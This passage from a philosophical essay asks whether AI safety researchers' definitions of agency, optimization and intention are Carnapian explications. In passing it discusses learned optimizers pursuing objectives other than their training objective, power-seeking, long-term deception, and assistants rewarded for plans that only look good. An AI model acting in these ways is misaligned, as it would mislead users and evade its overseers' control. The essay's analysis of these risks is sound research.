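This is a good reason to adopt definitions provisionally, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because some evidence arrives early. A definition that everything satisfies fails all five checks immediately, and Kenton and colleagues' definition cast doubt on a safety claim in the paper that introduced it. Provisional use is already common. Miehling and colleagues, for example, call functional agency their working definition. A team that adopts a definition provisionally should also say which result would make it choose another. Researchers can't wait for a catastrophe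 to check a prediction about one, so they have to test their definitions on less dangerous changes, such as a moved goal or an unfamiliar tool.

### Definitions that favour a conclusion

Someone who wants a risk argument to succeed could define an agent as a system that seeks power, which would make "agents seek power" true by definition. An opponent of the argument could instead require agents to have a single explicit goal that they never revise, and then point out that language models have no such goal. Rajcic and Søgaard make a related complaint about measurement, that people who probe for intentional behaviour "will of course find instances of it".

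A definition can't settle the whole argument in this way. If agents seek power by definition, the claim that advanced AI systems will be agents becomes the claim that they will seek power, which still needs evidence. Writing the same definition into both premises shows when someone's evidence is only about agents in a weaker sense, but it doesn't help to choose between two definitions that people use consistently.

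It is reassuring when a definition leads to conclusions that are inconvenient for the people who proposed it. Everitt co-wrote both the original claim about the recommender and the paper that cast doubt on it, so the definition in *Discovering Agents* wasn't shaped to protect that claim. But researchers can't count on this happening, so fixing predictions before seeing the results is a better safeguard.

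Suppose two mice live on the icy row where the cheese is usually on the right, and both always choose right. One wants the cheese and the other goes right out of habit. MEG gives both the maximum score of 0.69 for cheese, because right is the only best choice. An experimenter using Kenton and colleagues' test moves the cheese to the left and finds that only the first mouse switches. Supporters of each definition then write down what each mouse will do if the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mice slip more often than not. Supporters of MEG have to make the same forecast for both mice based on the score, while those who rely on adaptation will expect only the first to reverse its choice again.

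For a fair comparison, both sides should have the same number of trials to study the mice, and someone else should choose the final change. With enough systems, even a moderate advantage becomes clear. If one side assigned a probability of 0.9 to what each of 20 systems actually did and the other assigned 0.6, the evidence would favour the first side's forecasts by about 3,300 to 1.

The main papers make only parts of such a comparison. Kenton and colleagues compared their definition with its predecessor by reasoning about the rock, but did not apply either definition to data. Everitt and colleagues came closer by applying three measures to the same models, but all three measures were their own, and they report the agreement between tasks as an observation rather than a prediction made in advance.

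The studies from 2026 are hard to compare because they use different tasks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what models report about their own motivation with their performance and choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test of whether models, like people, stick with a goal after a better one becomes available, and finds that most models differ from the human average. Neither result shows whether MEG or the block-stacking score would better predict these models' behaviour. Lassiter and Bent have started a public catalogue of tests, grouped into interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. Researchers could use it to choose common tasks for comparing definitions.

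## Are published definitions of agency explications?

A researcher can use Carnap's method without having heard of it, and a formal definition may still only be an attempt to match intuitions. Critics need to know whether a definition is meant as an explication or as a match to intuitions, because a counterexample that doesn't make the definition less useful matters only in the second case.

### Four marks

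An explication leaves marks that a reader can look for in a text:

1. Stated purpose: the text names a use for the definition that is specific enough to favour it over some alternative.
2. Explicit replacement: the text gives rules for a new concept in a more exact framework, such as probability theory, and offers it in place of the old one.
3. Overruled intuitions: the text accepts at least one verdict that many people would find odd, and gives a reason.
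4. Defence by results: the text supports the definition with theorems, measurements, predictions or decisions, and not just with cases it classifies correctly.

An implicit explication has these marks but doesn't use the word "explication". A purpose and an exact framework are weak evidence of explication by themselves, because conceptual analysis can have both. The philosophers who tried to repair the definition of knowledge after Gettier, for example, could have written every version in formal logic and still abandoned each one at the first counterexample.

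### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a contest between two kinds of description. A device is a system that we describe directly, by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that we describe by the goal it pursues. Their observer considers many possible devices and many possible agents, gives each a prior probability, and works out how likely each would have been to produce the observed behaviour. Let M_d be the average of these likelihoods over the devices, weighted by their priors, and M_g the corresponding average over the agents. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

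$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground. The network that proposes moves for AlphaGo is more like an agent, even without search, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

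The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible device's next move depends on its previous move and what is in the square ahead. Each possible agent heads for one balloon and sometimes makes mistakes. The odds favoured an agent by about 900 to 1 when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and a device by more than 200 million to 1 when it ran in circles for 25 steps.

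Other results are less obvious. On one path the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, much higher than for the direct path to the magenta balloon. Longer paths give the observer more evidence, so a clumsy agent can be easier to recognise than an efficient one. On another path the triangle seemed to switch from one balloon to another. When the observer considered only agents that never change their goals, the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. When the observer also considered agents that can change their goals, the odds were hundreds of trillions to 1 in favour of an agent.

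Orseau and colleagues' definition is clearly an exact replacement for Dennett's idea, but its purpose is vague. They wanted a mostly non-anthropocentric definition of agency and suggested that it might help people design environments that bring out agent-like behaviour. They also overruled the intuition that a triangle that follows walls wants to avoid them, classifying it as a device because a simple reflex explains its path. That result is weaker than it looks because avoiding walls was not among the four goals included in their observer model.

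Their evidence is hard to classify. They tested the method mostly on paths where readers would already have known the answer, which looks like intuition-matching. But they left "the extent to which it matches human judgements" as a question for later, so agreement with people can't have been their main standard. They also noticed that one way of setting the priors might make everything look like an agent, and suggested giving agents lower priors to compensate. Even someone with no intuitions about agency would have reason to make this change, because a definition that fits everything can't distinguish agents from other things.

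### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by how it changes over time. The system tends to move from any configuration in a broad set, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't require a separate part that does the optimizing. A building site with its workers is one optimizing system, because the house gets built even if someone knocks down a wall.

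Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It holds an estimate x and repeatedly changes it to reduce (x² − 2)²:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2).$$

Starting from 1, the first step gives 1.004. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and the estimate eventually returns to about 1.414. The essay claims that the program would recover from any number the computer can store, but this is false, because from −1 it moves toward the negative root and from 0 it stops immediately. We can show this by calculation, without consulting intuitions. The error is easy to fix, since the program still meets the definition with a smaller basin.

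By this definition a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, although a weak one, and so is a tree, which can grow back after someone cuts it down. A satellite isn't, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Few people would call a ball an optimizer, so Flint was willing to overrule intuition.

Yet Flint also recommends the definition because it handles two awkward cases from the researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water doesn't move from a larger set of configurations into a smaller one, so the bottle isn't an optimizing system. The other case is the human liver, which people need in order to earn money. An earlier definition by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky might therefore imply that the liver is optimizing for wealth. Flint declines to classify the liver, proposing instead to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer"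 and ask only whether the person and the economy together form an optimizing system. This is a replacement in Carnap's sense, since it gives up a question that people could ask with the old concept.

The essay offers many worked examples but hardly any results. A later reviewer noted that the definition is very close to that of an attractor, a standard idea in dynamical systems theory, so its value has to come from its applications. The reviewer found some of these unconvincing because the definition ignores learning. Pandemics and runaway global warming also involve optimizing systems, but they need very different solutions from AI risk. This objection treats the definition as an explication because it concerns the concept's usefulness, not whether bacteria seem like optimizers.

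### Optimizers that search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for whatever scores well on an objective it explicitly represents. Their purpose was to learn when training would produce such a system and how its objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on.

The best evidence that the definition of "optimizer" in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is an explication is in a footnote. "Risks from Learned Optimization" is ultimately concerned with optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. It assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but concedes that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". Someone matching intuitions would have asked whether search is necessary for being an optimizer, but the footnote considers whether it is necessary for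 the danger. Similarly, the paper allows that a bottle cap can be described as pursuing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but rejects this description because it is neither interesting nor useful.

The framework is less exact than it appears. Richard Ngo asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Without an answer, two investigators could examine the same trained network and disagree about whether it contains an explicit objective. The results are also tentative. The definition leads to the prediction that an optimizer will keep pursuing its own objective when circumstances change, even where this conflicts with the objective its developers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with people who decide not to have children, although evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing, but they describe the comparison with evolution as an analogy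 that wouldn't survive close scrutiny.

### Agency for arguments about power

Ngo wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals. In 2020 Ngo proposed six abilities that make a system more goal-directed:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action, including long ones
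- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by how good their outcomes would be
- scale, or taking into account effects that are far away or far in the future
- coherence, or being internally united behind the plan it judges best
- flexibility, or changing its plans as circumstances change

Each ability comes in degrees. Ngo didn't present the list as precise or complete, and gave no way to measure any item on it. But Ngo preferred it to other definitions for its usefulness. Defining agency as maximising a utility function doesn't tell us what to expect from powerful systems, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Dennett's strategy needs some prior idea of what goals a system is likely to have, which people may lack for a huge neural network.

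The list also doesn't guarantee the risk argument's conclusion. Ngo accepted that a system with all six abilities might never seek power if its goal was to remain subordinate to people.

### Agency for policy

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, are unusually open about choosing a definition of agency to fit their project. They study what can go wrong when people delegate tasks to AI systems, and they call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. In a footnote they call this "a shallow definition of agency" but "useful for our purposes here", and add that ethicists may need another. They accept that a robot may be an agent while it is working and just a piece of metal when someone recycles it. They also count image classifiers as agents, which many people would find odd. However, the definition is no more exact than the word "useful", so it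 hardly replaces the old concept with a more exact one.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to help people anticipate harms. They don't try to draw a line between agents and other systems. Instead they list four features that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it
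- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective
- long-term planning: how far its designers built or trained it to make connected decisions in pursuit of a goal, or to predict the distant future

A program that finds and summarises the literature on a topic by itself has more agency than a search engine, which leaves the user to choose and read the papers. Factory robots can run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues deny that these robots have agency because their actions affect only the product they are making. On this account, a system can be autonomous without being agentic. The purpose of their definition explains why the robots are excluded, since a system whose effects stay inside a factory is less likely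 to cause unforeseen harm elsewhere.

Other researchers have used the four features. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses them to characterise the systems it catalogues, rather than choosing between existing definitions. It reports that 19.4 per cent of these systems disclose a formal safety policy. But it changes the meaning of long-term planning, requiring a system to reason about a problem, make a plan and carry it out step by step. A climate model that forecasts the next fifty years has this feature as Chan and colleagues define it, but not as the index does. The index's use of the features is therefore only partial evidence that the original definition is fruitful.

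In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions from computer science and extract four dimensions that match the parts of their own definition: autonomy, efficacy (how much impact a system's actions have), goal complexity and generality. They grade systems on each dimension. Their autonomy scale adapts one engineers use for self-driving cars, and starts with systems that can act only as their users dictate.

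They want the grades to help people choose suitable rules, because a single standard for all agents would be too strict for some and too lax for others. For this purpose, they drop a requirement that many philosophers consider essential, that an agent have mental states like a person's. A robot can navigate a room and do complicated things there without beliefs like ours. They apply the dimensions to four existing systems, including Waymo's cars and AlphaGo. AlphaGo is an awkward choice because it plays only Go, while their definition requires action in several domains. This mismatch does little harm if officials use only the grades, but it would matter if a law applied to "AI agents" in general.

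### A definition made for removing agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define agency so that they can design an AI without it. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities but not pursue goals. They identify three pillars of agency: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to use it). They claim that dangerous agency requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI system.

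Their account of goal-directedness is the most original part. A system is goal-directed if it "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this standard, a classifier that developers train only to estimate probabilities accurately has no goal, but one that gives extra weight to one answer does. Suppose a scan has a probability *p* of showing a tumour, and the developers count errors on tumours twice as heavily in the usual logarithmic score. The estimate *q* that gets the best expected score is then

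$$q = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)}.$$

If *p* is 0.4, an evenly weighted classifier should report 0.4 and this one should report about 0.57. Few radiologists would say that this classifier has acquired a goal. Bengio and colleagues have a reason to say it has, because they want every question to have a single correct answer, which prevents the system from choosing an answer for its effects on the world.

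They state all this in words, and they argue for their claim about the three pillars without proving it. But the definition guides a design that removes goal-directedness and also limits affordances, in case one safeguard fails. It also shows where the design is vulnerable. They acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Anyone checking for the three pillars therefore has to examine the whole system, including the software around the model.

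### Active inference and the maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, want a new definition partly because they think autonomy and goal-directedness can't do "all the work that we would want a concept of agency to do", which sounds like Carnap. But another reason is to avoid a definition that "fails to reflect our intuitions about agency". They take their criteria from the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of human action. An agent's actions must be intentional (based on its own beliefs and desires), follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and be explainable by an observer in terms of those beliefs and desires.

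They express these criteria using active inference, a theory from neurobiology. In their model, beliefs are probabilities assigned to hidden states of the world, and desires are probabilities assigned in advance to observations the system prefers. The system chooses actions it expects to produce preferred observations and reduce its uncertainty.

To measure agency, they use empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that a choice of action A can carry about the next observation O:

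$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O).$$

They calculate it for a simple maze. Cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and an electric shock is on the other side. The system can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it has gone left or right, it is stuck there.

At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as a single option. Visiting the cue is a second option, so the system has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. A system stuck on one side has 0 bits, since nothing it does changes what it will see. A system that has visited the cue can choose between three predictable observations, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues call 0 bits low agency, 1 bit intermediate and 1.58 bits high.

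The calculation is exact, but it does little to support their definition. The same system has high agency after seeing the cue and none a moment after it reaches the cheese, so the number describes its situation as much as the system itself. The formula also leaves out desires. Suppose a panel has three buttons that light three different lamps. Any system that can press the buttons and knows which lamp each one lights has 1.58 bits of control, whether or not it has goals. Wilson and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that if they counted only the actions a cheese-seeking system would choose, its empowerment would always be zero. They also found that in a standard version of the maze, which distinguishes 24 observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the system visits the cue.

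They conclude, though the maze doesn't test it, that people can control low-agency systems only with external constraints, while high-agency systems require norms or changes to their preferences.

### A definition that appeals to intuition

The clearest appeal to intuition is in a definition of intention, a concept closely related to agency. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) claims that its definition "captures the intuitive notion of intent" and meets conditions set out by an earlier researcher. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of their action if some alternative action would be just as good for them were it guaranteed to produce that outcome too. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money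 anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if something else were certain to destroy it.

They then revise the definition to deal with more cases. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and no single reason would have been enough. The first version can't handle this, so the second lets an agent intend a set of outcomes together. A third version deals with chance. In one example, a spy's signal never reaches a submarine, but the submarine picks a direction at random and sails into a minefield anyway. These revisions follow the pattern of counterexample and repair in Plato's dialogues that Livengood described.

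But Ward and colleagues also prove that a system can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. Everitt and colleagues had found the same condition for an incentive to control a variable, so the theorem connects intentions with instrumental goals, which systems pursue as means to other ends. Ward and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an observer can identify intentions from behaviour alone, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does.

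They tested the definition on GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 advised them to chew an aspirin. Because the advice changed, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance on its way.

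The same test gave a stranger result with GPT-4, which translated instructions for making an explosive but refused after the user claimed to know them already. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. This could mislead someone checking a model for harmful intentions, so the case matters whichever standard one uses to judge definitions.

### The marks compared

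The verdicts in this table depend on what each text states. "Partly" under defence by results covers toy experiments, untested predictions and early applications.

| Definition | Stated purpose | Explicit replacement | Overruled intuitions | Defence by results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: agents and devices | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Flint: optimizing systems | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
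| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Ngo: six abilities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Korinek and Balwit: useful to describe by goals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chan and colleagues: four features | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: four dimensions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Bengio and colleagues: three pillars | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
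| Wilson and colleagues: active inference | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Ward and colleagues: intention | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only MEG clearly shows all four marks. The definitions with the clearest purposes tend to have the loosest frameworks, and most of the exact ones have vague purposes. One likely reason is that people who write about policy or risk have a decision in mind but no simple system to calculate with, while people who start with a formalism can easily test it on a toy example with a known answer.

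### Explication or intuition-matching?

On a charitable reading, these definitions are mostly explications with incomplete defences. The papers usually say what their definitions are for, and several present them as provisional or suited to one context. Korinek and Balwit's footnote and Hubinger and colleagues' doubts about search would be hard to explain if they were claiming to have found what agency really is.

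On a less charitable reading, researchers are just fitting formal definitions to their intuitions. Ward and colleagues' revisions fit this description, as does Wilson and colleagues' choice of criteria. *Defining optimization*, a set of research notes, lists "difficult cases" that a definition should handle. One is the objection that every system optimizes for exactly what it ends up doing. According to the notes, this isn't a serious challenge, but a good definition must still clear it up. Another is that very simple systems with attractors would count as optimizing, although most people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive.

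An appeal to examples doesn't settle which reading is right, because Carnap's method also begins with examples of how people use the old concept and requires the new one to resemble it to some degree. An author's reasons for changing a definition are more revealing. Ward and colleagues revise their definition in response to imagined cases, whereas Hubinger and colleagues identify a discovery about dangerous systems that would give them reason to look beyond their definition.

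The charitable reading seems right for the definitions designed for risk and policy, and for Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. It is partly right for Flint and for Orseau and colleagues, who also try to match intuitions. Wilson and colleagues come closer to just matching intuitions. Ward and colleagues also built their definition largely by matching intuitions, but it can still be a good explicatum, because the truth of their theorems doesn't depend on how they arrived at the definition.

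### Does every technical definition pass?

Someone might object that "implicit explication" is too loose to be informative. Almost every technical paper has a purpose mentioned in its introduction and a definition more precise than ordinary speech, so if those two features were enough, nearly all of them would count as implicit explications.

Even so, some definitions fail as explications. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a 2023 definition of "generative agents" as software agents that simulate believable human behaviour. This picks out a kind of program, but it uses the word "agents", so it can't replace the old concept of an agent with a more exact one. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief also fails as an explication if we treat it as its critics did, because they let a single intuitive verdict refute it.

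A stricter standard would require an author to overrule an intuition because of the definition's purpose, as zoologists did when they excluded whales from *piscis*. Chan and colleagues do this with factory robots, and Bengio and colleagues with classifiers. Ngo's list has a clear purpose but doesn't meet this standard, because Ngo never had to choose between that purpose and an intuition. Perhaps no one had yet raised a hard enough case.

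Readers can also be too quick to call a definition an explication, since it is easy to invent a purpose for someone else's definition. They should count only purposes that the author states, and check whether those purposes could give the author a reason to replace the definition. If investigators found a trained network that reliably pursued a dangerous objective without any internal search, it wouldn't be a counterexample to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which correctly implies that the network isn't an optimizer. But the worries they state would give them a good reason to replace the definition.

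## One concept of agency, several, or none

Researchers who give up a definition of agency could look for a single concept that fits every case, use several concepts for different purposes, or drop the concept of agency and describe each system by its separate traits. Hubinger and colleagues might face this choice if a dangerous network turned out to run no search.

A planning assistant is a good test case. Suppose someone tells a program that they want to move a small company to another city, and the program returns a detailed plan. The program plans as an agent would, but it doesn't seem to want anything. It carries out none of the steps and keeps no goal once the conversation ends.

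### True Names

John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that alignment researchers need "True Names", mathematical formulations of concepts that keep working even when someone optimises very hard against them. The argument starts from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide to something once people try to maximise the measure. In a story Wentworth retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded weight instead, it made heavy lumps of steel. A powerful AI system would optimise much harder than a factory manager, so a rough definition of what people want could fail much worse.

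Wentworth's example of a formulation that doesn't fail comes from security. Engineers are building a device that leaks a radio signal, and they make sure that the signal has zero correlation with the secrets inside. An adversary can still recover information with more sophisticated statistics. To see how, suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks Y = X². The correlation is zero because the covariance is zero:

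$$\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]=\mathbb{E}[X^3]-0=0.$$

Yet anyone who receives Y = 0 knows that X is 0. The engineers should have required zero mutual information, which measures how much Y reveals about X on average:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here I(X; Y) is 0.92 bits. When it is zero, X and Y are independent, and an adversary can't learn anything about X from any calculation *f* on Y, because I(X; f(Y)) is never greater than I(X; Y).

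Engineers who chose correlation would therefore have made a mistake, not just a less convenient choice. They would have expected zero correlation to mean that no information leaks, which is false however simple and exact correlation is as a concept. If agency has a True Name, a researcher who relies on some other definition to rule out dangerous behaviour could make the same kind of mistake.

Carnap denied that there is a single correct explicatum, but he could accept most of this. Correlation is the wrong measure only because the engineers want to leak nothing to any adversary. It would be adequate against an adversary who could measure only correlations. Mutual information also covers only the signal that the engineers put into the formula, so the device might still leak secrets through its power consumption. Facts about the world determine whether a concept serves a given purpose, and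 a purpose may be so demanding that only one concept serves it.

Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people expect. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models is a step in this direction, though only for agents that can achieve many goals on request. MEG isn't robust enough to pass, because a system trained to lower its MEG score for a list of variables could learn to pursue something that wasn't on the list.

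People sometimes succeed without True Names. Competition and reputation led factories to make good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. Wentworth accepts that alignment could also succeed by luck, but points out that people got markets and encryption wrong many times, and that the failures he expects from AI would look fine at first.

It is less clear that agency has a True Name. A commenter under the essay asked what the True Name of a crab would be, and added that an exact concept can be too remote to use. For example, the Standard Model of particle physics covers all the physics that matters for protein folding, but scientists still had to build AlphaFold to predict how proteins fold. Wentworth's search leads from goals to optimisation, world models, abstraction and counterfactuals, so it might produce a True Name for each of these but none for agency.

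If there is one concept of agency, whether the planning assistant is an agent isn't a matter of choice, and nobody yet knows the answer. If researchers proved that any program able to write good plans for many different goals will also resist interference under some conditions, the assistant would belong with other agents, however passive it looks. If planning and resistance turned out to be independent, it might not. Until researchers find out, a developer who decides that the assistant isn't an agent and infers that it is safe may be repeating the engineers' mistake.

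### Several concepts for several uses

*We are confused about agency* compares agency to life. Most living things share some features, such as DNA, and thermodynamics limits them all, but they use many different mechanisms. The essay suggests that agency is probably similar and recommends specifying which aspect of agency is confusing. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of an ant colony, which finds another route when someone blocks its path, although each ant follows simple rules. The colony is an agent under most definitions, but an economist might call it a market, and people in other disciplines would describe it in other ways.

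The philosopher Maud van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, wanted to know what "agent" should mean for AI systems that do scientific research. The four folds are ways of modelling agency, not four senses of the word. Van Lier took three of them from earlier work by Sarkia and added conceptual modelling:

- Gricean modelling, named after Paul Grice, starts with a very simple imagined creature and adds abilities only as it needs them to survive in harder conditions.
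- Analogical modelling compares an AI system with something more familiar, such as a human scientist, a microscope or a corporation.
- Theoretical modelling looks for general conditions that any agent meets, whatever it is made of.
- Conceptual modelling compares what people mean by "agent" in these models and in laboratories, to check whether they are talking about the same thing.

The results depend on the modeller's purpose. Nyholm wanted to know who is responsible when a machine kills someone, and ranked systems largely by how much supervision they are under. Van Lier ranked imaginary scientists, from one that learns how its environment works by trial and error to one whose contributions other scientists accept. A program could rank high on one scale and low on the other.

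For theoretical modelling, van Lier borrows three conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent represents how things are, represents how it requires them to be, and intervenes when the two don't match. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the next experiment and a robot carries it out. The algorithm can't intervene by itself, but the laboratory as a whole might meet all three conditions. By the same reasoning, the planning assistant isn't an agent while it only returns text. If someone connects it to software that can hire movers and sign leases, the combination may be an agent until the move is finished.

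A simple way to keep several concepts apart is to number them. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, did this to point out that something can be an agent in one sense but not in another. For the planning assistant, one might distinguish three senses:

| Sense | Use | Is the planning assistant one? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent₁: acts without a person approving each action | Rules about payments and contracts | No, if it only returns a plan |
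| Agent₂: would behave differently if its actions had different effects | Predicting behaviour in new conditions | Yes, if it revises its plans when it learns of the change |
| Agent₃: keeps a goal from one task to the next | Looking for long-term deception | No |

These answers don't conflict, just as Carnap's two concepts of confirmation don't. But numbering the senses doesn't show how they are related. Three senses allow six claims of the form "every agent₁ is an agent₂", and the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared allow 42. Anyone whose argument moves from one sense to another has to establish the relevant claim.

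Grote and Huang (2026), in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, describe the confusion that can arise when researchers lose track of a term's different senses. Some use "robustness" for a model's ability to withstand deliberately altered inputs, and others for its ability to cope with natural changes in the data. Two papers may then seem to disagree about whether a model is robust even though they measure different things.

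### Only the separate traits

In a LessWrong post, *Agency is not a natural kind (and why that might matter for alignment)*, SJ Beard argues that "agent" is a useful description but doesn't mark a basic division in the world. Beard uses "natural kind" to mean a category with a clear boundary, or one based on a clear property that everything has to some extent, and agency doesn't seem to Beard to be either.

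Beard draws a comparison with Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit thought that being the same person as before consists only in other facts, such as how someone's memories, intentions and character developed from earlier ones. These facts usually go together, so "the same person" summarises them well. But suppose surgeons could transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, and both survivors remembered the same childhood. Once we knew everything about their bodies and memories, we would learn nothing more by asking which of them was the original person.

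Beard thinks "agent" likewise summarises facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. The word works well for people, who generally make plans, carry them out and remember their goals the next day. The planning assistant makes plans but does neither of the other two, so the word doesn't summarise it accurately.

On this view, we should replace the question of whether the assistant is an agent with questions about how far ahead it plans, who carries out the plans, whether anything stores its goals, and what its training rewarded. The question about training could matter most. If developers rewarded the assistant for plans that users rated highly, it may have learned to write plans that look good but aren't. This is one of the failures that worry Wentworth, and it can happen even if the assistant has no lasting goal.

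Ngo also started from traits, but wanted to build useful concepts out of them. A closer precedent comes from machine learning. According to Grote and Huang, Krishnan proposed in 2020 that researchers stop talking about "interpretability" and instead specify what they need to know about a model, such as how uncertain a prediction is.

Beard mainly worries that people who treat agents as a natural kind also assume that real agents maximise utility and that humans are imperfect versions of them. One argument for this is that an agent that doesn't maximise utility will waste resources by trading in circles, like Omohundro's driver. Beard replies that someone can lack a preference between two options without being exploitable. Suppose a good writer has no preference between their career and a career in law, or between law and a slightly worse writing career. They could swap writing for law, then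 law for the worse writing career, and end up with something they like less than their original career. They can avoid this by refusing any swap that isn't a definite improvement, without ranking writing against law.

One reply to the post was that a concept only has to be useful to count as a natural kind. On a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a concept that is useful in science is as natural as concepts get, and a stricter standard might also rule out much of biology. Beard conceded that our interests help determine which boundaries seem clear, so the remaining dispute is mostly about the term "natural kind". For explication, it matters whether the traits go together in AI systems as they do in people, because a concept supports general statements only if they do. The traits might go together even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that nobody can measure goal-directedness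 objectively.

Another commenter argued that economic pressure will make goal-directed systems a real class, because an AI that could run a company by itself would be so profitable that someone will try to build one, whatever safety researchers think of the concept. Beard answered that real firms depend on people who care about their reputations and about one another, as well as on incentives.

The economic argument is a good reason to keep some concept of agency. Knives are man-made, but they all have sharp edges because people want them to cut. Similarly, AI systems that developers select for finishing long projects should have a lot in common. They needn't be utility maximisers, though, and the lasting goal needn't be inside the AI model. A company could keep its goal in a file and show the file to a planning assistant every morning. The whole arrangement would pursue the goal for months,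 even though the assistant would remember nothing from one day to the next.

Beard also thinks that the choice of concept could affect the systems themselves. AI systems learn from text about AI, and developers design training around their ideas of what such systems are like, so Beard suggests that describing them as goal-directed could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is speculative, but if it is right, a definition could predict behaviour well partly because people had adopted it. Uranium does not have this problem. The physicist Leo Szilard told Manhattan Project workers to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, which was useful and harmless because the uranium behaved the same whatever anyone thought of it.

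### What the old word brings with it

Someone who has chosen a concept still has to name it. Chalmers distinguishes same-word engineering, which gives an old word a new meaning, from different-word engineering. Van Lier favours keeping "agent" because it is a better description than "instrument" of what scientists are trying to build, and because it connects their work with a large philosophical literature. The word also affects how people treat a system. We keep dogs on a leash because we expect them to act, even though we don't blame them for what they do.

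A new definition changes only part of a word's meaning. For Thomasson, that meaning consists of norms for when to apply the word and what to infer or do once it applies. A researcher who redefines "agent" changes when the word applies, but readers may go on drawing the old conclusions, such as that an agent has wishes or deserves blame. Grote and Huang see less of a problem when a borrowed word only inspires a technique, as "attention" inspired a mechanism in large language models. In their view, the problem arises when people use such words to interpret what a model does.

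*Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr 2023) gives the example of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A group of AI ethicists objected that the letter wrongly attributed agency to such systems, when the people who build them are the ones accountable. If "agent" suggests "responsible", calling a language model an agent can help its developers escape blame. And if the model can't respond to reasons as a responsible person can, perhaps no one will end up responsible.

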